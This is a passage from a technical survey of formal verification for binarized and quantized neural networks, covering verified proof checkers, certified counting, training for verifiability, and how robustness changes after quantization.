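| $x_1\vee x_2\vee x_3$ | the XOR constraint |
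| contradiction | the last four clauses |

To check the first line, the checker assumes that $x_1$ and $x_3$ are true. Two of the neuron's literals are then true, so $x_4$ would have to be true, but it is false. The checker only has to count true literals, however many inputs the neuron has. It stores each neuron's inputs as a bit string covering only the range of variables the neuron uses.

Before a proof reaches the checker, another program fills in which earlier constraints each step depends on. Neither that program nor the solver has to be correct, because a mistake in either leads to a proof that the checker rejects. Yang and colleagues built the checker, cake_xlrup-BNN, with CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. The checker has a machine-checked proof that it is correct down to its machine code.

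While Yang and colleagues were building the pipeline, it exposed a bug in the solver. When a neuron's output was false, the solver flipped the signs of the neuron's literals but not those of the watched literals that trigger updates, so the counts could go wrong and lead to false inferences. They say the bug would have been hard to find with ordinary testing.

A checked proof still covers only the formula. If the translation from the trained network to the formula is wrong, the checker will accept a proof about the wrong network. It could not have caught the mistaken overflow clauses in the first paper by Narodytska and colleagues, for example. Native constraints reduce this risk because they need no counting clauses. But the translation must still compute each threshold from the batch-normalization constants, with the right rounding and the right direction for negative $\alpha$.

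### How many answers the checker certified

Yang and colleagues used 960 robustness queries from the benchmark of Baluta and colleagues, whose networks take 10 × 10 black-and-white images of digits as input and have up to three hidden layers. Only 125 of the queries have no counterexample and therefore need a proof. Yang and colleagues compared their approach with CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver, on a clause encoding, and with RoundingSat on inequalities, each with its own proof checker. The time limit was 500 seconds.

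| | CaDiCaL | RoundingSat | CryptoMiniSat-BNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, out of 125 | 77 | 123 | 125 |
| Solved and proof checked | 77 | 67 | 124 |

The new pipeline certified 99% of the answers, compared with 62% for the better of the two alternatives. RoundingSat solved nearly every instance, but its checker, VeriPB, checked little more than half of the proofs in time.

Including proof checking, the new pipeline was 9 times faster than CaDiCaL's and 18 times faster than RoundingSat's. Each ratio covers only the queries that both pipelines finished, so it leaves out the ones the competitor couldn't finish. However, the networks are small, and the experiments don't include convolutional networks like those MiniSatCS handled. It is not yet known how large the proofs would be for those networks or how long they would take to check.

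### Certified counting

The same solver can also count counterexamples. Baluta and colleagues had built NPAQ, the first counter for BNNs with guaranteed error bounds, on top of a clause encoding. Auxiliary variables can inflate the count in such an encoding. With one-directional clauses, the comparator for $x_1+x_3\ge2$ leaves its unused first output free, so the single valid input produces two solutions. NPAQ's encoding guarantees that every valid input extends to at least one solution and that every solution comes from a valid input, so counting distinct inputs gives the right number. NPAQ finished 97.1% of 1,056 formulas within a limit of 24 hours per formula.

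Yang and colleagues count solutions with ApproxMC, which adds random XOR constraints that each remove about half of the solutions. Once few enough remain, it lists them all and doubles the count once for each constraint added. If 30 solutions remain after 10 constraints, the estimate is $30\cdot2^{10}=30{,}720$. With the settings in the experiments, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with a probability of at least 80%. A certificate records the solutions found, and the checker confirms them and also requires a proof that the list is complete. The solver has to support neurons and XOR constraints together to produce this proof. Users have to trust that the random choices were truly random, because the certificate cannot show this.

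With a limit of 5,000 seconds, the version with native neurons certified counts for 827 of the 960 queries (86%). The version with clauses found counts for 663 but certified only 41 (4%). Its certificates are very large because they have to list a value for every auxiliary variable in every solution. On the queries that both versions certified, the native one was 218 times faster on average. That average covers at most 41 queries, so the share of queries certified is a better measure of the practical difference.

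Native constraints help even without certificates, but much less. ApproxMC counted 770 of the queries when neurons were encoded as clauses, 816 when they were encoded as pseudo-Boolean constraints, and 868 when they were handled natively. The exact counter Ganak counted 424. With certificate generation on, the native version of ApproxMC counted 832.

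## Training networks that are easy to verify, from 2020

All the methods described so far start from a finished network. In 2020 two groups instead changed the training to produce networks that a solver could verify more easily. The largest speedups from this approach far exceed those from better solvers, but the resulting networks are often less accurate.

### Zero weights and constant neurons

*In Search for a SAT-friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) identified two features of ordinary BNNs that slow solvers down. First, no weight is zero, so every neuron in a fully connected layer counts over all its inputs. Second, reification, described earlier, leaves the outputs of many neurons unknown during the search.

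To shorten the counts, they used ternary weights. If $w$ is the full-precision copy of a weight that training keeps, its low-bit value is now

$$a=\begin{cases}\text{sign}(w) & \text{if } |w|\ge T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T$ (0.03 or 0.04) was chosen by looking at the weights of an ordinary trained BNN. An input with weight zero drops out of the neuron's constraint. In the paper's example, a neuron with weights (1, −1, 1) outputs +1 when at least two of three literals are true. If the weights become (1, 0, 0), the neuron copies its first input. Some of the networks were also trained with an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the training loss and so pushes more of them below $T$.

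To reduce the number of unknown outputs, they adapted stabilization, a method from earlier work by Xiao and colleagues on real-valued networks. Suppose a neuron outputs the sign of $z=0.1(-x_0-x_1+x_2+1)+0.2$, and $x_0$ and $x_1$ are −1 for every allowed input. Then $z$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the output is always +1 and the encoder can replace the neuron with a constant. To make this happen more often, they added the term $-\tanh(1+\ell u)$ to the training loss, where $\ell$ and $u$ are the lower and upper bounds on $z$. The term is lowest when both bounds have the same sign and are far from zero. On average, about 40% of the neurons became constant.

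The test network was fully connected and had 623,000 weights. The datasets were MNIST, MNIST with photo backgrounds, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing. The table gives test accuracy and the average number of clauses in a robustness query that allows changes of up to 5 grey levels.

| Training | MNIST | Clauses | Fashion-MNIST | Clauses | Photo backgrounds | Clauses |
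|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BNN | 96.5% | – | 82.1% | – | 74.3% | – |
| Ternary | 96.4% | 224,000 | 84.1% | 116,000 | 78.2% | 80,000 |
| Ternary, stabilized | 95.9% | 146,000 | 83.2% | 58,000 | 78.3% | 36,000 |
| Ternary, L1 | 96.0% | 20,000 | 83.7% | 115,000 | 78.4% | 53,000 |
| Ternary, L1, stabilized | 95.2% | 33,000 | 82.9% | 33,000 | 80.0% | 28,000 |

The ordinary BNN has no clause counts because most of its queries ran out of memory at 10 GB. Switching to ternary weights left only 32,000 to 41,000 nonzero weights. It lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on MNIST and raised it on the other two datasets. With this change alone, the solver Glucose settled at least 95% of the queries within 100 seconds in all but one setting. Stabilization made solving another three to six times faster. Approximate counting of counterexamples also became practical, finishing within ten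 minutes for about 80% of the vulnerable images.

However, a network that is easier to verify isn't necessarily more robust. On MNIST at 5 grey levels, the solver found attacks on 13 of 100 images for the ternary network with the L1 penalty. After stabilization, it found attacks on 43.

Narodytska and colleagues also suggested fixing the pattern of zeros in advance, so that neurons in a layer would share more of their partial counts, but they did not test this.

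### BinMask

Ternary weights work less well in convolutional networks. Jia and Rinard found that most of the zeros are in the fully connected layers, where they help least. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at many positions in the image, so each nonzero weight adds an input to many constraints. In their small MNIST architecture, the second convolutional layer has about 5% of the weights but accounts for roughly two thirds of all constraint inputs.

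Their alternative, BinMask, gives each weight $W$ a second trainable number $M$ that determines whether the weight is used at all:

$$\text{bin}(W)=\text{sign}(W)\cdot\frac{\text{sign}(M)+1}{2}.$$

The fraction is 1 if $M$ is at least zero and 0 otherwise. All the masks start positive, so the network starts dense. Training keeps shrinking the positive masks, so a small gradient is then enough to switch off an unimportant weight. A ternary weight has to pass through zero to change its sign. BinMask sets a weight's sign separately from whether the weight is zero. It also removes the threshold $T$, which had to be tuned together with the penalty on the weights.

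Here is the comparison on MNIST for changes of up to 0.1 of the pixel range, with 40 test images and a limit of one hour per image:

| | Ternary | BinMask |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros in each of the four layers | 16%, 40%, 84%, 36% | 91%, 90%, 83%, 92% |
| Zeros overall | 81% | 84% |
| Test accuracy | 97.59% | 97.35% |
| Mean solving time | 756 s | 0.002 s |
| Median solving time | 4.3 s | 0.002 s |

Mean solving time fell by a factor of almost 400,000, but six images that reached the time limit account for most of the 756 seconds. The median fell by a factor of about 2,000. By a rough count, the constraints had only about a quarter as many inputs in total, so solving time evidently grows much faster than formula size.

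BinMask alone did not make the large architecture easy to verify. Without any defence against attacks, the mean time on MNIST was 2,522 seconds with ternary weights and 2,595 with BinMask, and about 70% of the images timed out in both cases. BinMask again spread the zeros more evenly, but the average neuron still had a threshold of more than 100.

### Cardinality bound decay

Jia and Rinard therefore penalized high thresholds directly. For their networks, which use activations of 0 and 1, a neuron's threshold before rounding is

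$$b=(\text{number of weights equal to } {-1})-\frac{\beta}{k},$$

where $k$ and $\beta$ are the slope and intercept of batch normalization. Gradient descent can lower $b$ by adjusting these constants. The penalty, called cardinality bound decay, adds

$$\eta\,\max(b-\tau,\,0)$$

to the loss for each neuron, with $\tau=5$.

They argue that low thresholds should help because sequential counters get smaller and a solver with native counting can determine the output of an "at most $b$" neuron sooner, once $b+1$ literals are true.

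The last reason concerns entropy, which measures how unpredictable the output is. Suppose the $n$ literals were independent fair coin flips. The neuron would then output 1 with probability

$$p=2^{-n}\sum_{i=0}^{b}\binom ni,\qquad H=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

where $H$ is the entropy in bits. It is highest when $b$ is near $n/2$. With 20 inputs, a threshold of 10 gives 0.98 bits, a threshold of 5 gives 0.15, and a threshold of 3 gives 0.014. A solver that has to guess the output of a low-threshold neuron would almost always guess correctly.

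Real activations are not independent coin flips, so this argument can't predict how much faster the solver will be. It does suggest what the speed may cost, since a neuron whose output is almost always the same passes on very little information. The effect on the large architecture, trained against attacks of up to 0.3 of the pixel range on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, was:

| Penalty $\eta$ | MNIST: mean threshold | Mean solving time | Accuracy | CIFAR-10: mean threshold | Mean solving time | Accuracy |
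|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 148.3 | 2,443 s | 98.9% | 123.8 | 206 s | 53.9% |
| 0.00001 | 4.3 | 32.8 s | 97.4% | 3.1 | 0.010 s | 40.8% |
| 0.0001 | 3.2 | 0.009 s | 97.0% | 2.7 | 0.009 s | 38.8% |
| 0.0005 | 2.7 | 0.005 s | 96.3% | 2.1 | 0.009 s | 35.2% |

On MNIST, this looks like a good tradeoff. On CIFAR-10, even the weakest penalty lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points, although it also raised accuracy under attack from 15% to 27%. The strongest penalty, used for the main results, seems a poor choice for CIFAR-10. Compared with the weakest, it lowered accuracy by almost six more points and raised verifiable accuracy by less than one. These numbers come from single training runs, so small differences may be noise.

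### Adaptive gradient cancelling

Fast verification is of little use if the solver finds a counterexample for every image. The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training, which attacks the training images and trains on the results. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes an image in small steps that increase the loss, while keeping the image within the allowed distance of the original.

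PGD needs gradients, which BNN training gets from the straight-through estimator. The usual version cuts the gradient off when the input $r$ of the sign function $q=\text{sign}(r)$ lies outside the range from −1 to 1. If $g_q$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $q$, this gives

$$g_r=\begin{cases}g_q & \text{if } |r|\le1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With this rule, Jia and Rinard got networks that withstood PGD but not the solver. Their replacement, adaptive gradient cancelling, fades the gradient out gradually:

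$$g_r=\big(1-\tanh^2(\alpha r)\big)\,g_q .$$

With $\alpha=1$, a neuron at $r=2$ still passes back 7% of the gradient, where the old rule passed back nothing. They chose the value of $\alpha$ that made PGD most successful, reasoning that a stronger attack indicates more useful gradients. For the large networks, they also used MiniSatCS to search for adversarial examples for images that PGD had failed to attack, and added the ones it found to the training.

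On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, the large network did as follows:

| Gradient rule | Accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Verifiable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off at 1 | 35.4% | 22.8% | 11.1% |
| Smooth, $\alpha=1$ | 38.8% | 25.0% | 14.7% |
| Smooth, adaptive $\alpha$ | 35.2% | 24.7% | 20.1% |
| Adaptive $\alpha$ and solver's counterexamples | 35.0% | 26.4% | 22.6% |

Verifiable accuracy doubled, while accuracy under PGD rose by less than four points. Testing with attacks alone would have missed most of the improvement and made the original network look twice as robust as it was.

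### Speed and accuracy against real-valued networks

Jia and Rinard compared their results with those Xiao and colleagues published in 2019 for real-valued networks of the same architectures. Xiao and colleagues had also trained their networks for easy verification, and they verified them with a mixed-integer solver. Both groups limited solving to 120 seconds per image. The times below include building the formula.

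| Dataset, radius | Size | BNN accuracy | Real-valued accuracy | BNN verifiable | Real-valued verifiable | BNN time | Real-valued time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | small | 97.4% | 98.7% | 89.3% | 94.3% | 0.016 s | 5.5 s |
| MNIST, 0.1 | large | 97.5% | 99.0% | 91.7% | 95.6% | 0.11 s | 157 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | small | 94.3% | 97.3% | 66.4% | 80.7% | 0.015 s | 7.1 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | large | 96.4% | 97.5% | 77.6% | 59.6% | 0.12 s | 204 s |
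| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | small | 46.6% | 61.1% | 26.1% | 45.9% | 0.027 s | 66 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | large | 47.4% | 61.4% | 30.5% | 41.4% | 0.18 s | 366 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | small | 37.8% | 40.5% | 18.9% | 20.3% | 0.033 s | 61 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | large | 35.0% | 42.8% | 22.6% | 19.8% | 0.18 s | 422 s |

Verifying the BNNs was 338 to 2,441 times faster, with no timeouts. For the large real-valued networks, building the problem usually took most of the time, because the mixed-integer encoding needs bounds on the hidden neurons for every image.

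Jia and Rinard describe the verifiable accuracy as comparable in most cases. That is generous for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the best BNN in the table has a verifiable accuracy of 30%, compared with 41% to 46% for the real-valued networks. The BNN is ahead in two rows, but verification of the real-valued networks timed out on 24% and 5% of the images in those rows, which is more than enough to explain the difference. Xiao and colleagues also tested their large networks on only 1,000 images.

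Training the small BNN against stronger attacks helped a little. Trained against attacks of size 8/255 and tested at 2/255, it reached 32.2% verifiable accuracy. It classified only 37.8% of the unperturbed images correctly, so it was robust on most of the images it got right.

These figures are from 2019 and 2020, and training methods for real-valued networks have improved since. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes newer methods that train on a mixture of real attacks and computed worst-case bounds to better balance accuracy and provable robustness. De Palma improves this balance further by training the network to match the internal features of an adversarially trained one. However, provable robustness still significantly reduces accuracy.

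### Interval training for integer networks

For networks with more than one bit, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, train on bounds that follow the integer arithmetic. Each value in the network becomes an interval with a centre $\mu$ and a radius $r$. A weighted sum turns these into

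$$\mu_i=\sum_jw_{ij}\mu_j+b_i,\qquad r_i=\sum_j|w_{ij}|\,r_j ,$$

and the method then rounds and clamps $\mu_i-r_i$ and $\mu_i+r_i$ exactly as the device would. This is sound because rounding and clamping never reverse the order of two numbers.

The earlier fixed-point neuron has weights 3 and −2, bias 5, and a right shift by two bits. For inputs 5 and 2, the sum was 16 and the output 4. If each input can change by 1, the radius is 3 + 2 = 5, so the sum lies between 11 and 21. After the shift, the output lies between 2 and 5.

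If the correct class is $c$, and $\underline y$ and $\overline y$ are the lower and upper bounds on the scores, the training loss is

$$\sum_{i\ne c}\max\big(0,\ \overline y_i-\underline y_c\big).$$

A loss of zero means no wrong class can score higher than the correct one, although one may tie with it. The straight-through estimator passes gradients through the rounding.

After training, the same bounds serve as a verifier. If they don't prove an image robust, the verifier runs a PGD attack. If that fails, it splits the input region in half along its widest dimension and checks each half separately. The procedure is complete because there are finitely many integer inputs, so in the worst case it splits until each region contains a single input, where the bounds are exact. This could take exponentially many splits, but everything runs on graphics processors, unlike the constraint-solving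 methods that Giacobbe, Henzinger and their colleagues had used.

The table shows the certified accuracy of 8-bit convolutional networks, with 20 seconds per image, next to the results of the two earlier groups.

| | MNIST, radius 1 | MNIST, radius 4 | Fashion-MNIST, radius 1 | Fashion-MNIST, radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giacobbe and colleagues | 92% | 0% | 44% | 0% |
| Henzinger and colleagues | 99% | 53% | 76% | 36% |
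| Lechner and colleagues | 98.8% | 95.6% | 80.0% | 59.8% |

The earlier groups verified smaller networks without training them for certified robustness, and Henzinger and colleagues used only part of the test set, so the gains are better evidence for the training than for the verifier. An ablation supports this, since the verifier left 19.2% of the Fashion-MNIST images undecided at radius 4 without any splitting and 18.5% with it.

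On CIFAR-10 the method largely failed. Depending on how strongly training shrank the weights, the network reached either 83.1% accuracy with no certified robustness, or 39.6% accuracy with 34.1% certified at radius 1. Lechner and colleagues traced the problem to clamping. In a 4-bit layer, for example, an interval from −3 to 20 becomes 0 to 15. Moving either end of the original interval slightly doesn't change the clamped one, so the gradient is zero and the network can't learn to narrow the interval. They suggested adapting the range of each layer to the intervals instead of to the ordinary activations.

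### Networks made of truth tables

A network's building blocks can also be designed so that each has a small formula. *Truth Table Net* (Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues, 2024) uses filters that read at most 16 bits and output one. Each filter contains two small convolutions with real-valued weights and a nonlinear function between them. After training, a computer runs each filter on all of its possible inputs, at most $2^{16}=65{,}536$, and records the results in a truth table. The real-valued weights are then no longer needed.

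Their example filter has four inputs and 20 weights. For the input (0, 0, 0, 1), the first convolution and the nonlinear function pass on values whose weighted sum is $-5\cdot3+4\cdot4=1$, so the filter outputs 1. It outputs 0 for the other 15 inputs. The filter therefore computes

$$v\Leftrightarrow(\neg x_0\wedge\neg x_1\wedge\neg x_2\wedge x_3),$$

which takes five clauses and no counters. For up to 12 inputs, a standard algorithm finds the smallest such formula.

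On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 2/255, a network of nine-input filters had 49.2% accuracy and 32.3% verifiable accuracy, slightly better than the large BNN of Jia and Rinard. Verification took 0.06 seconds per image instead of 0.18. On MNIST with perturbations of up to 0.3, the network was less robust than Jia and Rinard's, with 66.2% verifiable accuracy compared with 77.6%, but it didn't need a specialized solver. Benamira and colleagues tried nine SAT solvers on those MNIST queries, and even the slowest averaged 0.0033 seconds.

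They also report verifying these networks more than a thousand times faster than α-β-CROWN, a leading verifier for real-valued networks, does on its benchmark networks. They acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison, because the networks are different.

### Networks made of logic gates

Logic gate networks use an even smaller building block, a gate with two inputs. The connections are random and fixed, and training only chooses which of the 16 possible gates goes at each position. During training, each position holds a weighted mixture of all 16 gates, each written as a smooth function, such as $ab$ for AND. After training, only one gate remains at each position. The score of a class is the number of its output gates that are true.

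A single gate takes at most four clauses, so the gates of a network with three layers of 300 need at most 3,600. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, used this compactness to check global properties, which concern all possible inputs instead of the neighbourhood of one. They encode two copies of the network and ask whether

$$\Phi(x,x')\wedge \text{conf}(f(x))>\kappa\ \Rightarrow\ f(x)=f(x')$$

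holds for every pair of inputs. Here $\text{conf}$ is the winning class's share of all true output gates, and $\kappa$ is a chosen confidence level. For global robustness, $\Phi$ requires $x$ and $x'$ to be similar. For global fairness, it requires them to be identical except for a sensitive attribute such as gender. Without the condition on confidence, almost no useful classifier would pass, because there are always similar inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary.

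The experiments used five tabular classification tasks, such as predicting income or credit risk, with 7 to 16 features each. For each network, Kresse and colleagues searched for the lowest $\kappa$ at which the property holds. The fairness search finished within eight hours for all networks except most of the German Credit networks with more than 100 gates per layer, which timed out. Individual queries on one of the largest networks for COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, took less than 10 seconds. Solving time depended mostly on the number of output gates, which determines how finely the network measures confidence.

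They also checked that some input reaches the confidence level at which the guarantee begins, because otherwise the guarantee would cover no inputs. For the two-class income task, the robustness guarantee covered no inputs when each numerical feature could change by 4 or 5 steps.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) puts the limit of earlier global-robustness verifiers for ordinary networks at tens of neurons. That limit can't be compared directly with a network of 900 gates, because a gate does far less than a neuron. Accuracy on the same tasks is a better comparison, and nearly all the logic gate networks matched or exceeded the accuracy reported in earlier work on verifying ordinary networks for confidence-based global properties.

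### Would people deploy these networks?

Narodytska and colleagues assumed that designers would accept changes to training as long as accuracy didn't suffer. Accuracy is roughly maintained on handwritten digits and small tabular datasets. Logic gate networks are also attractive in practice because they can run directly as circuits on a chip.

Verifiable networks are much less accurate on colour photographs than the binarized network that Courbariaux and colleagues trained in 2016, which classified about 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The verifiable ones classify less than half correctly, partly because they are smaller. For the large architecture of Jia and Rinard, accuracy was 67.5% with BinMask and no adversarial training, 63.2% after adding the penalty on thresholds, and 47.4% after also training for robustness at 2/255. In this case, training for robustness reduced accuracy much more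 than the penalty did.

Truth-table networks can be more accurate, but the more accurate versions are harder to verify. Increasing the number of inputs per filter from 6 to 12 raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 50.1% to 70.8%, but it also raised the number of gates from 565,000 to 189 million. The versions that reached 84.6% on CIFAR-10 and 41.6% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, begin with a layer of floating-point weights.

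A less accurate network could still be useful as a check on another. Jia and Rinard combined two MNIST networks into a pair that rejects any image on which they disagree, and verified the pair. With changes of up to 0.3, attacks could fool the better network on 22.4% of the images and the pair on 17.2%. The pair's accuracy was 93.3%, compared with 96.4% for the better network.

For robust image classification today, a real-valued network is probably the better choice, since it is more accurate and, at small radii, provably robust on more images. A binarized network is most useful when there are many queries, or when the proof has to cover the device's exact arithmetic, which the mixed-integer proofs in the comparison do not.

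## Robustness proved at full precision can fail after quantization, from 2020

Giacobbe and colleagues found in 2020 that a network that is robust in real arithmetic may not be robust after quantization. A proof about the original network therefore doesn't necessarily cover the 8-bit copy that runs on a phone or microcontroller, even if the copy is about as accurate. Quantization can also make a non-robust network robust. Adding bits doesn't reliably help, because robustness can disappear and return as the precision increases.

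### Why more bits can give a worse answer

Rounding 5/16 to the nearest available value gives 1/2 with one fractional bit, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three. With three bits, 5/16 is halfway between 1/4 and 3/8, and the usual rule rounds halves up. The result falls and then rises as bits are added, so any cutoff between 1/4 and 3/8 separates the two-bit value from the other two.

Truncation can also break the order between precisions. When a device drops the extra bits of a positive number, keeping more bits never lowers the result. For example, 5/16 becomes 0, 1/4 and 1/4 with one, two and three fractional bits. But if the next layer has a negative weight, a value that is too low makes the sum too high, so keeping more bits can lower the sum.

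Giacobbe and colleagues built a tiny network that shows this. It has one input $a$, four hidden neurons in a chain and two outputs:

$$h_1=\tfrac12,\quad h_2=\tfrac32h_1,\quad h_3=1-h_2,\quad h_4=\tfrac32h_3,\qquad y_1=8h_4,\quad y_2=a .$$

The chain does not depend on the input, so $y_1$ is a constant, and the network predicts class 1 as long as $a < y_1$. One fractional bit is enough to store every weight and bias exactly, so the only errors come from truncating the result of each multiplication.

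| | Real numbers | 3 fractional bits | 2 fractional bits | 1 fractional bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $h_2$ | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| $h_3$ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| $h_4$ | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| $y_1$ | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

With two bits, $h_4$ drops from 3/8 to 1/4, and the output weight of 8 turns this error of 1/8 into an error of 1. With one bit, the error starts earlier, at $h_2$, which is too low by 1/4. This makes $h_3=1-h_2$ too high by 1/4, so $y_1$ is above its true value.

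Now take the input $a=3/2$, which the network assigns to class 1 at every precision, and let it change by up to 1. The largest allowed input is 5/2, which is below both 3 and 4, so the network is robust in real arithmetic, with three bits and with one bit. With two bits, $y_1$ is only 2, so 5/2 is an attack. Checking only the three-bit and one-bit versions would miss it.

The opposite can happen too. The input $a=9/2$ belongs to class 2, and if it can change by up to 2, the smallest allowed input is again 5/2. This is greater than the two-bit value of 2, so the two-bit network is robust, but less than 3 and 4, so the other versions are not. Those versions don't all fail on the same inputs. At $a=7/2$, the one-bit network gives the wrong class, while the three-bit network gives the right one.

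Rounding to nearest doesn't fix the problem. With halves rounded up, $y_1$ would be 3 with three fractional bits, 4 with two and 0 with one.

### Three ways to be wrong

Suppose an engineer verifies the real-valued network and deploys the quantized one. The check can mislead in three ways:

- A missed attack: the real-valued network is robust around an image, but the quantized one is not.
- A false alarm: the real-valued network has an attack, but the quantized one is robust.
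- An attack that does not transfer: both networks are vulnerable, but the attack found for the real-valued network fails on the quantized one.

Missed attacks are the most dangerous, because the engineer has a valid proof for the full-precision network but not for the deployed one. False alarms waste effort, for example on retraining a network that was already safe on the device. An attack that does not transfer still leads to the right verdict, but it is useless as a test case for the deployed network.

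### How often it happened on handwritten digits

Giacobbe and colleagues measured all three on MNIST. They trained a network of 890 neurons, with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 10 outputs, then quantized it to between 6 and 10 bits. The inputs kept their original 8 bits. They checked the real-valued network with Reluplex, a complete verifier for ReLU networks, and the quantized versions with a bit-precise encoding solved by the SMT solver Boolector.

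The experiment used the first 300 test images and allowed changes of one grey level on the first 200 and two on the rest. At least one method ran out of time on 56 images, which leaves 244 for the comparison. The table gives the number of images for the first two errors, and the last column gives the share of real-valued attacks that did not transfer.

| Bits | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Missed attacks | False alarms | Attacks that did not transfer |
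|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 61 (25.0%) | 8 (3.3%) | 8% |
| 7 | 91.8% | 86.5% | 16 (6.6%) | 4 (1.6%) | 6% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 7 (2.9%) | 1 (0.4%) | 10% |
| 9 | 94.3% | 91.4% | 1 (0.4%) | 1 (0.4%) | 20% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 91.4% | 1 (0.4%) | 1 (0.4%) | 20% |
| Real-valued | 94.7% | 91.4% | – | – | – |

Reluplex found 223 of the 244 images robust. Of those 223 results, 61 were wrong for the network quantized to 6 bits, 7 at 8 bits, and 1 each at 9 and 10 bits.

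The 6-bit figure probably overstates the danger of relying on a full-precision proof. The paper defines robustness relative to the network's own prediction, but it also treats the gap between accuracy and robust accuracy as the share of non-robust images, which only works if misclassified images count as not robust. On this reading, the 6-bit network misclassified 65 images without any attack, and only 9 more were classified correctly but attackable. At least 52 of the 61 missed attacks would then be plain errors, which an accuracy test would reveal. At 8 bits, accuracy was only 2.5 points below the original, so the 7 missed attacks are more worrying, though 7 images are a small sample.

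The last column covers too few attacks to establish a trend, since its percentages match 1 attack out of 13, 1 out of 17, 2 out of 20 and then 4 out of 20 twice. Attacks do seem to transfer less well as precision rises, and Giacobbe and colleagues suggest that attacks on more precise networks have to be more closely targeted.

In practice, robustness also did not always increase with the number of bits. Some images were robust at 7 bits but attackable at 9 and 10, and others were attackable at 7 bits but robust at 8. Robust accuracy over the whole set still rose steadily up to 9 bits. This network needed 7 bits for accuracy above 90%, but 9 bits for robust accuracy above 90%.

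Attacking the quantized network directly could not fully replace verifying it. An iterative gradient attack missed 3 of the attackable images at 6 bits, 4 at 7 bits, 2 each at 8 and 9 bits, and none at 10 bits.

These results come from one small network that was quantized crudely, by truncation with a single power-of-two scale. The training method also seems to matter. *QVIP* (2022), which presents an integer-programming verifier for quantized networks, reports that extra bits could greatly improve robustness after quantization-aware training but not after post-training quantization, while accuracy stayed similar across bit widths.

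### A fairness property that weakened with fewer bits

Giacobbe and colleagues checked a grade predictor for gender bias. It estimates students' maths scores, from 0 to 100, using details such as parental education and whether the student took a preparation course. In the data, which covered 1,000 students, male students scored about 5 points higher on average than female students. To find the largest possible gap between the predicted scores of two students who differ only in gender, they raised the permitted gap until the solver proved that no pair exceeded it.

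| Bits | Mean test error | Largest gap between such students |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.46 | 22 points |
| 7 | 4.14 | 17 points |
| 8 | 4.37 | 16 points |
| 9 | 4.38 | 15 points |
| 10 | 4.59 | 15 points |

The 6-bit network had a slightly lower test error than the 10-bit network, but its worst case was 7 points worse, which an average error would not show. The property got steadily worse here as the number of bits decreased, but quantization does not guarantee such a regular pattern. Because the features are few and discrete, running the network on every pair of students would probably have given the same answer without a solver.

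### The case that 8 bits are close enough

Most deployed quantized networks use 8 bits, and recent attack studies suggest that 8-bit networks usually have the same weaknesses as their originals. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, tested networks that recognize imagined movements from EEG recordings of brain activity. At 32 bits, PGD, the gradient attack described earlier, cut one architecture's accuracy from about 57% to 22.8%. Accuracy under attack was 22.6% after post-training quantization to 8 bits and 22.5% after quantization-aware training.

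They also made attacks on one version and tested them on the other. They measured transfer efficiency, which is the accuracy loss from transferred attacks divided by the loss from direct attacks, so a value of 1 means that both reduce accuracy equally. With post-training quantization, it was 0.994 from 32 bits to 8 and 0.997 in the opposite direction. Most of these experiments simulated the 8-bit arithmetic, but in a run on a small edge computer, using 8 bits where its software supported them, 95% to 98% of predictions matched those from the simulation.

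Quantized networks have sometimes looked much more robust than their originals, but this may be because the attacks used to test them were unsuitable. Rounding removes the gradient, so an attack that relies on small changes in the score has nothing to follow. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, cite an earlier experiment on CIFAR-10 in which an attack based on random search left an 8-bit network 82.3% accurate and its 32-bit counterpart only 6.1%. To avoid this problem, they queried the target 50,000 times and trained a full-precision imitation on its answers. PGD attacks made on the imitation reduced accuracy from about 85% to 38.0% for the 8-bit network and 40.2% for the 32-bit network.

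Results vary more for adversarial patches, which replace a small area of the image instead of changing every pixel slightly. Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025), in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, made patches on 32-bit networks and applied them to quantized versions. On one CIFAR-10 architecture trained with quantization-aware training, the success rate of one kind of patch fell from 87% at 32 bits to 85% at 8 bits and 77% at 2 bits. For another kind, it fell from 96% to 64% and 49%. Post-training quantization to 8 bits lowered the success rate on an ImageNet network from 91.8% to 62.1%. A patch that works on most images is still a serious threat, but a drop of about 30 points shows that attacks do not always transfer fully to 8-bit networks.

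Studies of language models also disagree on whether quantization improves or reduces robustness. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025), which attacked code-generating models, reports that the quantized model was more robust in 51.59% of the experiments and the original in 42.86%. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) describes inputs that made only the quantized version of a model comply with harmful requests.

### Average transfer and a guarantee for each input

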